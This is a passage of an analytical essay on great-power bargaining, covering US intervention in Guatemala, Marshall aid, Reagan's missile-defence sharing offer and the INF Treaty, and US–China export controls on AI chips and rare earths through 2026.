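The United States gave even less weight to the rules in Guatemala. Jacobo Árbenz, who was elected president in 1950, began redistributing uncultivated land in 1952, including some owned by the United Fruit Company, an American firm. He offered compensation based on the value the company had declared for tax, but the company considered this far too low. In 1953 Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to remove Árbenz.

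A few hundred exiles invaded in June 1954, supported by a handful of CIA aircraft and a radio station that greatly exaggerated their strength. The Guatemalan army could have beaten them, but its officers refused to fight, largely because they feared that American troops would come next. Árbenz resigned on 27 June.

Guatemala had an elected government and belonged to institutions that were supposed to protect it. The charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), which the United States had signed in 1948, forbade intervention in another member's affairs "for any reason whatever". Guatemala appealed to the UN Security Council. The American delegation argued that the OAS should deal with the complaint, and the Council voted five to four to keep it off the agenda. Britain and France abstained under American pressure.

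United Fruit had influential friends in Washington, but the historian Piero Gleijeses concluded from American and Guatemalan evidence that fear of communism mattered more than the company's losses. Árbenz was close to Guatemala's small communist party, and he had bought weapons from Czechoslovakia after the United States refused to sell him any. Ikenberry could fairly reply that his claim about stability after 1945 concerns the industrial democracies, which did not include Guatemala. But that would limit his theory to how a leader treats countries whose cooperation it needs.

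### Rival, democracy or institutions

Britain's experience helps show how much rivalry with the Soviet Union influenced American aid. In August 1945 Truman abruptly ended Lend-Lease, the programme that had supplied Britain during the war. Britain then had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States at 2% interest and promise to let foreigners change pounds freely into dollars. When it did so in July 1947, it lost dollars so quickly that it had to stop after five weeks. Less than a year later, the United States was giving Britain money instead of lending it. Britain had been a democracy throughout, but American fear of the Soviet Union had grown. Congress approved the Marshall Plan a few weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia.

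The choice of recipients also suggests that the United States gave aid more to counter the Soviet Union than to support democracy. Portugal received Marshall aid although it was a dictatorship, and communist Yugoslavia began to receive American help after it broke with Stalin in 1948. That year Marshall told Latin American governments, which seemed to be in little danger from Moscow, not to expect a similar plan, although several of them were elected.

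Rivalry alone does not make a leader generous, however. The Soviet Union also had a powerful rival, yet the economist Paul Marer estimated that it took about $14 billion out of Eastern Europe in the decade after the war, roughly as much as the Marshall Plan put into Western Europe. The Soviet Union needed resources more and had fewer to give, because the war had devastated it while the American economy grew. It also relied on the Red Army to keep friendly governments in power, whereas Western European governments had to win elections, which American aid could help them do. Although the United States did not require recipients to be democracies, democracy still mattered because it gave the United States a reason to use money instead of force.

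Timing is Ikenberry's best evidence that fear of Moscow was not the whole explanation. American officials had designed the IMF and the World Bank by 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an ally, and NATO survived the Soviet collapse. However, the United States made its largest gifts only once its rivalry with the Soviet Union had begun.

The superpowers also differed in how they treated allies that wanted to withdraw. Hungary announced on 1 November 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and Soviet tanks crushed its government within days. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's joint military command and told American forces to leave the country. The United States had less at stake than the Soviet Union, since France remained in the alliance, but it still had tens of thousands of troops and a network of bases there, which it withdrew by the following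 spring.

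## Reagan's offer to share missile defence and the 1987 missile treaty

By early 1950 the American atomic monopoly had ended and communists had taken power in China. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, argued that talks with Moscow would achieve little until the West had created "situations of strength". NSC-68, a secret policy review that April, likewise advised the government to rearm first and negotiate seriously later. This doctrine became known as negotiation from strength, and the Australian scholar Coral Bell wrote a book about it. Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book, *Negotiation from Strength*, says Americans liked the phrase because it blended two theories of diplomacy, one of them liberal and optimistic. People who wanted more weapons could support the policy, and so could those who wanted talks, although it always put talks second.

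Bell objected that the point at which the West would be strong enough to negotiate kept moving further away. In March 1952 Stalin proposed talks on a united, neutral Germany. Western governments hardly explored the offer, because they wanted West German troops on their side first. West Germany joined NATO in 1955, but by then the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons. A government that feels weak wants to wait until it is stronger, but once it feels strong it sees little reason to hurry, and its rival keeps arming in the meantime.

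Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, followed the doctrine further than most. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* examines why he both launched the largest peacetime military build-up in American history and signed the only treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. She argues that Reagan saw no contradiction between the two.

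### Why a shield could look like a threat

On 23 March 1983, in his televised *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, Reagan (1983) asked scientists to find a way to stop ballistic missiles in flight. He said his decision offered "a new hope for our children in the 21st century". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers and interceptors in orbit, and critics called it Star Wars. A nationwide shield would have broken the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay almost undefended so that neither could hope to start a nuclear war and survive it.

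Even a poor shield could be useful to a country that struck first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 80 of them. If the Soviet Union launches them all, 920 get through and the shield makes almost no difference. But if the United States attacks first and destroys 900 on the ground, the shield can stop 80 of the remaining 100, and only 20 get through. Reagan admitted in his speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

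American analysts reasoned about Soviet defences in the same way. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders would not trust their defences against a full attack, but would find them valuable against a weakened retaliation. Soviet leaders also connected SDI with other American weapons, including new missiles due to arrive in Europe later that year.

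By June 1986 Reagan understood why the Soviets opposed SDI. In guidance to his officials, printed in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote that they "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage". He wanted to reassure them in stages. Both countries would continue their research and invite each other to watch any tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles. Once the tests showed that a system worked, its owner would share it with the other side, and eventually with "all responsible nations".

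### Reykjavik

Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the American record, Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also recalled the years when only the United States had atomic weapons, saying, "We could have dictated to the whole world but we didn't". This overstated American restraint, because the United States had too few bombs at the time to dictate very much.

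Gorbachev replied that he could not take the promise seriously. The Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", he said, so sharing their most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". His complaint had some basis. Washington had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union since 1978, and in 1982 Reagan had tried to stop European firms from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline. Reagan answered that he would give up SDI if he thought others would not benefit from it. According to the American notes, he argued the next morning that sharing was in America's interest, because the technology would not threaten anyone if it were available to all countries.

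The two leaders came close to an agreement. Both accepted a 50% cut in long-range nuclear weapons within five years. In the last session, recorded in the US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said, "Let's do it."

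The talks between Reagan and Gorbachev failed over whether to confine SDI research and testing to laboratories. Both were willing to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, but Gorbachev wanted the laboratory restriction during that time. Reagan insisted on any testing the treaty permitted, and his government read the treaty loosely. He said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and that scientists would eventually have to go outdoors to test what they had built. Gorbachev said people at home would call him a fool if he accepted this. He had warned earlier that a side that lost out in an agreement would work to undermine it.

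### What the promise left unsolved

Reagan seems to have been sincere, since he pressed the idea on his own officials, some of whom disliked it. But his sincerity did not solve the commitment problem. Under the final American proposal, neither country could deploy defences before the end of 1996, and Reagan had to leave office in January 1989, so a later president would have had to keep his promise. By then the United States might have had a working shield while the Soviet Union had none, and the Soviet Union could not have made Washington share it. Like Baruch, who offered to hand over American bombs last, Reagan offered to share the decisive technology only after the United States had it.

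A later president would also have had a good reason to refuse, because a missile shield is less effective once an enemy knows how it works. In December 1985 Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, suggested that the two countries jointly control defences in space. Officials from several agencies studied the idea and advised against it. In a 1986 memorandum to Reagan, John Poindexter explained that joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. The officials also drew up criteria for any better plan, which had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking an advantage, respect American limits on technology transfer, and resist countermeasures. A plan that met the last two criteria by keeping the technology secret would have had trouble reassuring Moscow.

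Reagan's advisers understood "sharing" more narrowly than Gorbachev might have. In February 1987, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Shultz reminded colleagues that they were offering "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said the idea of sharing had always terrified some people. When Reagan suggested an international defence against missiles, Weinberger asked whether the United States would go ahead without Soviet agreement. Reagan rejected any need to wait, replying, "Hell no! We would press forward."

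Shultz told Reagan in June 1986 that the main aim was to "lock in SDI" for later administrations. He evidently feared that a future president might abandon the programme, yet the sharing offer required Gorbachev to trust future presidents to keep a much harder promise.

Reagan's best answer was that both countries would have destroyed their ballistic missiles before either deployed a shield. A shield then could not help either country attack first, and it would protect both against cheating or a "madman". He compared it to the gas masks that people kept after governments outlawed poison gas. Destroying the missiles first would have removed much of the immediate danger, but engineers would still have known how to build them. If the two countries had rearmed, the one with a shield would have had a large advantage.

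Gorbachev's demand that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory dealt with the problem more directly, because it would have slowed the shift in power itself. He argued that ten years of laboratory work should be enough for Reagan, and he may have been right, since SDI was so far from producing a working system. But that also makes his own refusal hard to defend. A Soviet commission chaired by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Both men gave up enormous cuts in existing weapons because they could not agree on limits to SDI testing.

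Moscow would also have learned little about American intentions from a delay in deployment. At the February meeting Shultz pointed out that the administration had already offered to wait seven years, and Weinberger answered that this "entailed no real cost to the SDI program". To send a credible signal, Reagan would have had to risk something he valued, such as outdoor testing.

Soviet engineers planned ways to defeat an American missile shield, so Soviet leaders did not have to rely on American promises about it. Podvig's evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. In July 1985 the government approved large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, many of them older projects that the industry had relabelled. After Reykjavik it concentrated on cheaper ways to defeat a shield. Engineers studied missiles that burned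 their fuel faster or rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, and weapons to destroy the shield's satellites. They also considered giving the huge SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that defenders would face many targets soon after launch. The Soviet Union never deployed most of these measures, but having the plans made its leaders more willing to reduce their missiles while SDI continued.

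### Missiles for Europe and the dangers of 1983

The leaders had made more progress at Reykjavik on medium-range missiles, which the two governments had argued about since the 1970s. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe but not the mainland United States. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) in Western Europe from 1983, and meanwhile to offer talks on limiting such weapons. NATO governments hoped the planned missiles would persuade Moscow to bargain and the talks would make the deployment acceptable to European voters.

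In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older medium-range missiles. Moscow would have had to destroy existing weapons to stop a NATO deployment that had not begun, and it refused. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise on a walk in the woods near Geneva that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and excluded Pershing IIs. Both governments rejected it. Soviet leaders had some reason to wait, because hundreds of thousands of Western Europeans were demonstrating against the American missiles and might have stopped the deployment without any Soviet concessions.

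Despite the protests, the first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November 1983, and the West German parliament approved the Pershings on 22 November. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks the next day.

That autumn was one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a war with only five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and Soviet spies had orders to look for signs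 of a surprise attack.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war, and some doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack during Able Archer. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". The build-up was only one cause, and the Soviet pilot who fired on the airliner was not responding to it. But the Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, which left little time to check an alarm. According to Podvig, Soviet engineers worked hard to ensure that Moscow's defences could intercept it. Any credit the build-up receives for the later treaty has to be weighed against the chance that a less careful officer than Petrov would have been on duty.

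The Soviets' fear of attack may have helped change Reagan's policy. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that they were so afraid that Americans should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a softer speech about relations with Moscow. That November the two governments agreed to resume talks, which opened the following March.

### The treaty and its inspectors

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev accepted a plan to remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet Union could keep 100 warheads in Asia and the United States 100 on its own territory. He also left British and French missiles out of the count, which he considered a major concession. But he refused to sign unless Reagan also accepted limits on SDI. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records that two days later he told the Politburo, the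 Soviet leadership, that "only the package" would do. Yegor Ligachev, another Politburo member, had considered a separate deal on medium-range missiles but decided against it.

Gorbachev changed his mind within five months, and on 28 February 1987 his government offered a separate treaty. The Americans presented a draft on 4 March, according to the US Department of Defense. By July the Soviet side had agreed in principle to exchange data and let inspectors visit missile sites. Gorbachev then gave up the 100 warheads in Asia and agreed to ban shorter-range missiles as well. The last serious dispute was over the American warheads for West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled it in August by promising to dismantle the missiles.

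Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those without nuclear warheads. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
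|---|---|---|
| Range 1,000–5,500 km | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles) | 889 (654 SS-20, 155 older ballistic missiles, 80 cruise missiles) |
| Range 500–1,000 km | 169 (Pershing IA) | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, mainly because it had so many with shorter ranges. The difference in warheads was even larger, since each SS-20 carried three. Both countries could remove a missile's nuclear material and guidance equipment for reuse before destroying it.

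The treaty provided for five types of on-site inspection. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The fifth type was permanent monitoring outside two missile factories, one at Votkinsk in Russia and the other at Magna in Utah. The Federation of American Scientists notes that up to 30 inspectors lived at each site to check what came out. Votkinsk had to be watched closely because it still made a long-range missile with a stage that resembled part of the SS-20.

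These rules meant that neither government had to rely on the other's promises about its missiles, because each had a good chance of detecting cheating before it fell far behind. Reagan's offer to share missile defence had no similar protection. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

### Strength, Gorbachev or reassurance

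People who credit Western strength for the treaty can point out that it closely resembled Reagan's 1981 proposal. Moscow rejected that proposal while it hoped protesters would stop the American missiles, and accepted similar terms after NATO had deployed them. The Pershing missiles clearly worried Soviet leaders, and without them the United States would have had much less to trade.

On this view, the economy also mattered. Gorbachev told the Politburo after Reykjavik that an agreement would have made it easier to develop the Soviet economy, "and this is the main thing". In the same meeting he said Americans were under an illusion that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union, and Ligachev denied that the Soviet side had made concessions under American pressure. They had no foreign audience to persuade, but politicians may hide weakness even from colleagues. Podvig finds no evidence that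 SDI or the Soviet response to it added much to Soviet military spending, because most of the expensive projects had begun years earlier.

The main difficulty with the argument from strength is that Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same NATO missiles but did not make similar concessions. Andropov's negotiators walked out of the talks, and Chernenko's government agreed to return but did not significantly change its positions. Gorbachev was willing to accept larger Soviet cuts and let foreign inspectors into missile bases. In December 1988 he also announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, without requiring NATO to do the same. He might therefore have reduced the SS-20s even if NATO had deployed nothing, though probably not to zero.

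Gorbachev's reasons for separating the INF Treaty from SDI are less clear. Podvig emphasises growing confidence in countermeasures, but the Soviet government did not approve the full countermeasures programme until July 1987, several months after the February offer. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research by 30 October 1986, but the Iran–Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and force Poindexter out. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, also publicly urged him to drop the link between the treaty and SDI.

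Reagan's reassurance helped Gorbachev at home. Podvig argues that talks with Washington gave Soviet leaders an alternative to the arms programmes that their defence industry wanted, while SDI strengthened supporters of confrontation. Reagan's enthusiasm for abolishing nuclear weapons, which alarmed some of his own officials, probably made it harder to portray him as planning a first strike. He also accepted the treaty when Gorbachev did, although many American conservatives wanted him to refuse.

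The deployed missiles seem to have given NATO something valuable to trade, and Gorbachev's change of policy best explains why the trade happened when it did. SDI is a much weaker example of successful bargaining from strength. Former defence secretary James Schlesinger called it "the quintessential bargain chip", according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, but Reagan would not trade it, whereas Hughes had offered to give up his unfinished battleships in 1921. In Reagan's defence, Moscow eventually accepted large cuts in long-range weapons without an American promise to limit SDI. The two countries agreed to those cuts in the START treaty, signed in July 1991, almost five years after Reykjavik. START left each with about 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and the United States never built Reagan's missile shield.

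## Controls on AI chips and rare earths, and the technology each side offers

The Soviet economy never depended much on American goods, but China and the United States depend on each other's goods, so either can hurt the other by refusing to sell. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that train and run AI models. In 2025 China began restricting exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets.

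### How a chokepoint works

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this use of economic ties "weaponized interdependence". They pointed out that networks tend to become lopsided, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. Most traffic then passes through a few hubs, whereas many people had expected trade to spread power around by making every country need the others. A government with legal power over a hub can watch who deals with whom (the "panopticon effect") or cut somebody off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian service through which banks send each other payment instructions. American officials searched its records for terrorists' money after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks.

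An advanced AI chip depends on several such hubs. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of the world's supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of it, using machines that print microscopic circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, calls chipmaking equipment "a decisive point of strategic leverage". China's factories have to print their best chips in several passes on older machines, which ruins more of the chips and makes the usable ones expensive.

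A chokepoint lasts only while customers cannot find or build another supplier. A government that wants to use one also needs authority over the company that controls it. ASML is subject to Dutch law, but the United States has indirect power over it because its machines contain American parts, and the United States claims the right to control foreign goods made with American technology.

### From chip limits to country quotas

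The first broad American controls, in October 2022, in effect banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. They also covered chipmaking tools. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its best chips and kept selling them to China until officials extended the controls to cover them a year later. It then designed the H20, a much slower chip that was still good at running trained models. The American government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025.

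The controls on tools could not work without allies, because the 2022 rule stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still do so. The Dutch government had already let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China expire in 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's older machines in September. Chinese factories stocked up on whatever they could still buy, and in 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales.

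According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the United States dragged the Netherlands and Japan into its export controls "unwillingly". Dutch and Japanese ministers had security worries of their own, so US pressure was probably only part of the reason they joined. But Washington could press them. In December 2024 it extended its claim of authority over foreign-made tools and exempted countries with equivalent controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The two countries kept authority over their own companies by regulating them much as Washington wanted.

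In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips by country. Eighteen close allies could have bought almost freely. Most other countries would have had a basic quota of roughly 50,000 chips over three years, with more for governments that accepted American security conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had no quota. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

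### Chips that Beijing kept waiting

The United States then reversed its policy on sales to China. In July 2025 the administration said it would allow the H20 again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is considerably stronger but not Nvidia's best, and in January 2026 the US government began to consider licences case by case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months. The United States required the chips to pass through its territory on their way from Taiwan and charged a 25% tariff on them.

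Far fewer chips reached China than these announcements suggested. Levi Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number. Each was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

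Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing was keeping them off the mainland. Nvidia can hardly have sold all of those chips for $2.4 billion, or $4,000 each, so either it had not yet sold most of them or the reported number is too high.

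### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. A new American rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says remote access should not become a way around limits on physical shipments.

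Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, or 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. The largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that pool their work count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

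The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are largely exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. By Platt's account, Victorian Britain seldom asked for that kind of exclusive privilege.

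### China's answer

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but refining them is difficult and dirty, and China does most of it. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining above 90%. In April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries had stopped some production lines for lack of rare-earth magnets. Western firms also complained that Chinese officials wanted details of their products and customers before approving a licence, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

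The shortage quickly brought concessions. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software imposed weeks earlier. In late September Washington extended its trade blacklist to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. China replied in October with much wider controls, which for the first time covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. American chip rules had long covered foreign-made goods in the same way. Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side agreed to suspend its latest measure for a year.

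| Chinese controls | What they cover | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begun in April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium for magnets | In force |
| Announced in October 2025 | Five more rare earths, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and some refining and battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to the United States, from December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

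On 9 November, Beijing announced the current suspension of the October controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Beijing gave no reason for making the suspension only two months long. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports the suspension of the mineral ban.

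Here too, deliveries fell short of promises. In November 2025 the White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths, which would in practice remove the controls. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a year later shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. A former Chinese official said Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", so that it still has something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. This protects China if the United States breaks its own promises, but American officials will find it hard to tell whether China is being cautious or never meant to deliver.

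### What each side offers everyone else

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software, with help from government lenders. Promoters call such a package the "American AI stack". Chhabra supports exporting it, because whoever supplies most of the world's AI infrastructure will have great influence over how people use AI.

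A foreign government that buys the American package gets the best technology but still depends on American permission. According to reports in May 2025, when Trump visited the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates could receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies' data centres there. Six months later, the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42, an Emirati firm, and Humain, a Saudi one. The authorizations only permitted shipment, and customers still had to wait for the chips.

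Chinese companies have already delivered much of the technology they offer. Many release their AI models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own computers. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

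Chinese companies that release models for download are sharing a real benefit, and one that is harder to take back than a subscription, because Beijing cannot switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. But users still need chips to run the models, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good ones for China. Many of the models also avoid subjects that Beijing censors. The companies could stop releasing new models, and might do so if they took the lead.

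Their openness is also weak evidence of how China would behave if it were ahead. Companies that are behind can win customers by being cheap and open, and they have no superior product to ration. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, July 2025) observed that China trailed in both compute and models, so it had no realistic way to restrict exports of them. China does lead in rare earths, and it has restricted exports of those.

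China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to keep AI from becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such a body might give poorer countries a say in the rules, which the American programme does not offer. But Li's proposal did not commit China to provide a specific amount of compute or money.

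Leicht worries most about "middle powers" such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe, whose access to AI depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. In one of the essay's scenarios, the United States guards the best technology while China spreads cheaper versions. Countries then have to choose between costly access to the frontier and a cheaper product that may later prove inadequate. By late 2026 the world somewhat resembled this scenario, although Washington was still trying to export its technology while also restricting access to it. It was also considering a rule that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

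### What the controls achieved

The controls have probably kept China further behind than it would otherwise be, but they have not produced a long lead. Leicht put the best open models, such as DeepSeek's, roughly half a year behind in mid-2025. Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind in April 2026, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic proposes as a goal. A six-month gap is a larger difference in quality when models are improving faster, so the difference may have grown even if the delay did not.

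Chan believes that the controls slowed Chinese labs by making large amounts of compute hard to get. The labs kept up partly by making their models more efficient, by using smuggled and rented chips, and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They were also short of money, so they would have had much less compute than American labs even without the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

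The evidence that the controls sped up the development of Chinese substitutes is stronger. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese firms had 41% of it by 2025. Their market share overstates the quality of their chips, because many customers could not legally buy better ones. China had also wanted its own chip industry for decades before the controls. But Chan thinks the American restrictions greatly intensified that effort and may eventually speed up Chinese progress in chips. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese firm, planned to make 500,000.

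Supporters of the controls doubt that China will catch up soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chhabra testified in December 2025 that the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese chips, and that American companies probably produced a hundred times as many chips. That hundredfold lead is unlikely to have lasted if the Chinese firms came anywhere near their targets for 2026, because American companies would have had to produce over 100 million AI chips that year to keep it. China will find the gap in quality harder to close without EUV machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

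Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that relaxing a control may not undo its effects. Chinese companies needed compute and could now get American chips, but Beijing still held most of them back to protect its own chipmakers. It also had good reason to expect an unreliable supply. Washington had blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In November 2026, after Huang resigned from Nvidia, Washington quickly tightened the rules on other chips. The next official can withdraw an American licence, and a country that has been cut off once will go to great lengths to avoid depending on one. British machine makers lost customers to Belgium in much the same way. The United States has reacted similarly to China's controls. In July 2025 the Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

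At least in 2025, China's controls on rare earths did more to push the United States to negotiate than American chip controls did to push China. The American government withdrew its software restrictions and suspended its new blacklist rule in deals that eased the supply of magnets. But China's leverage did not prevent the rule on rented chips, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Each government can hurt the other, and neither clearly has a position of strength. That may be why their truce has survived but has to be renewed every few months.

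The two governments have begun to talk about AI itself. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Ben Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that regular talks would begin by November. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI. These agreements undermine the Cairo Review essay's claim that American controls would rule out progress on AI safety, but they don't show that the controls helped. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls.

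### Security or domination?

The security case for chip controls is that the same chip can help design a medicine or plan a cyber-attack, and a seller cannot control how it is used after delivery. China's government also directs civilian technology to its armed forces. Chhabra argues that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the factor within American control that matters most to whether China catches up. Anthropic gains commercially from the controls because it competes with Chinese labs, but that does not make the argument wrong. Chan is more sceptical of what controls can achieve, but also wants to keep American technology out of China's military and preserve a lead in the most advanced models.

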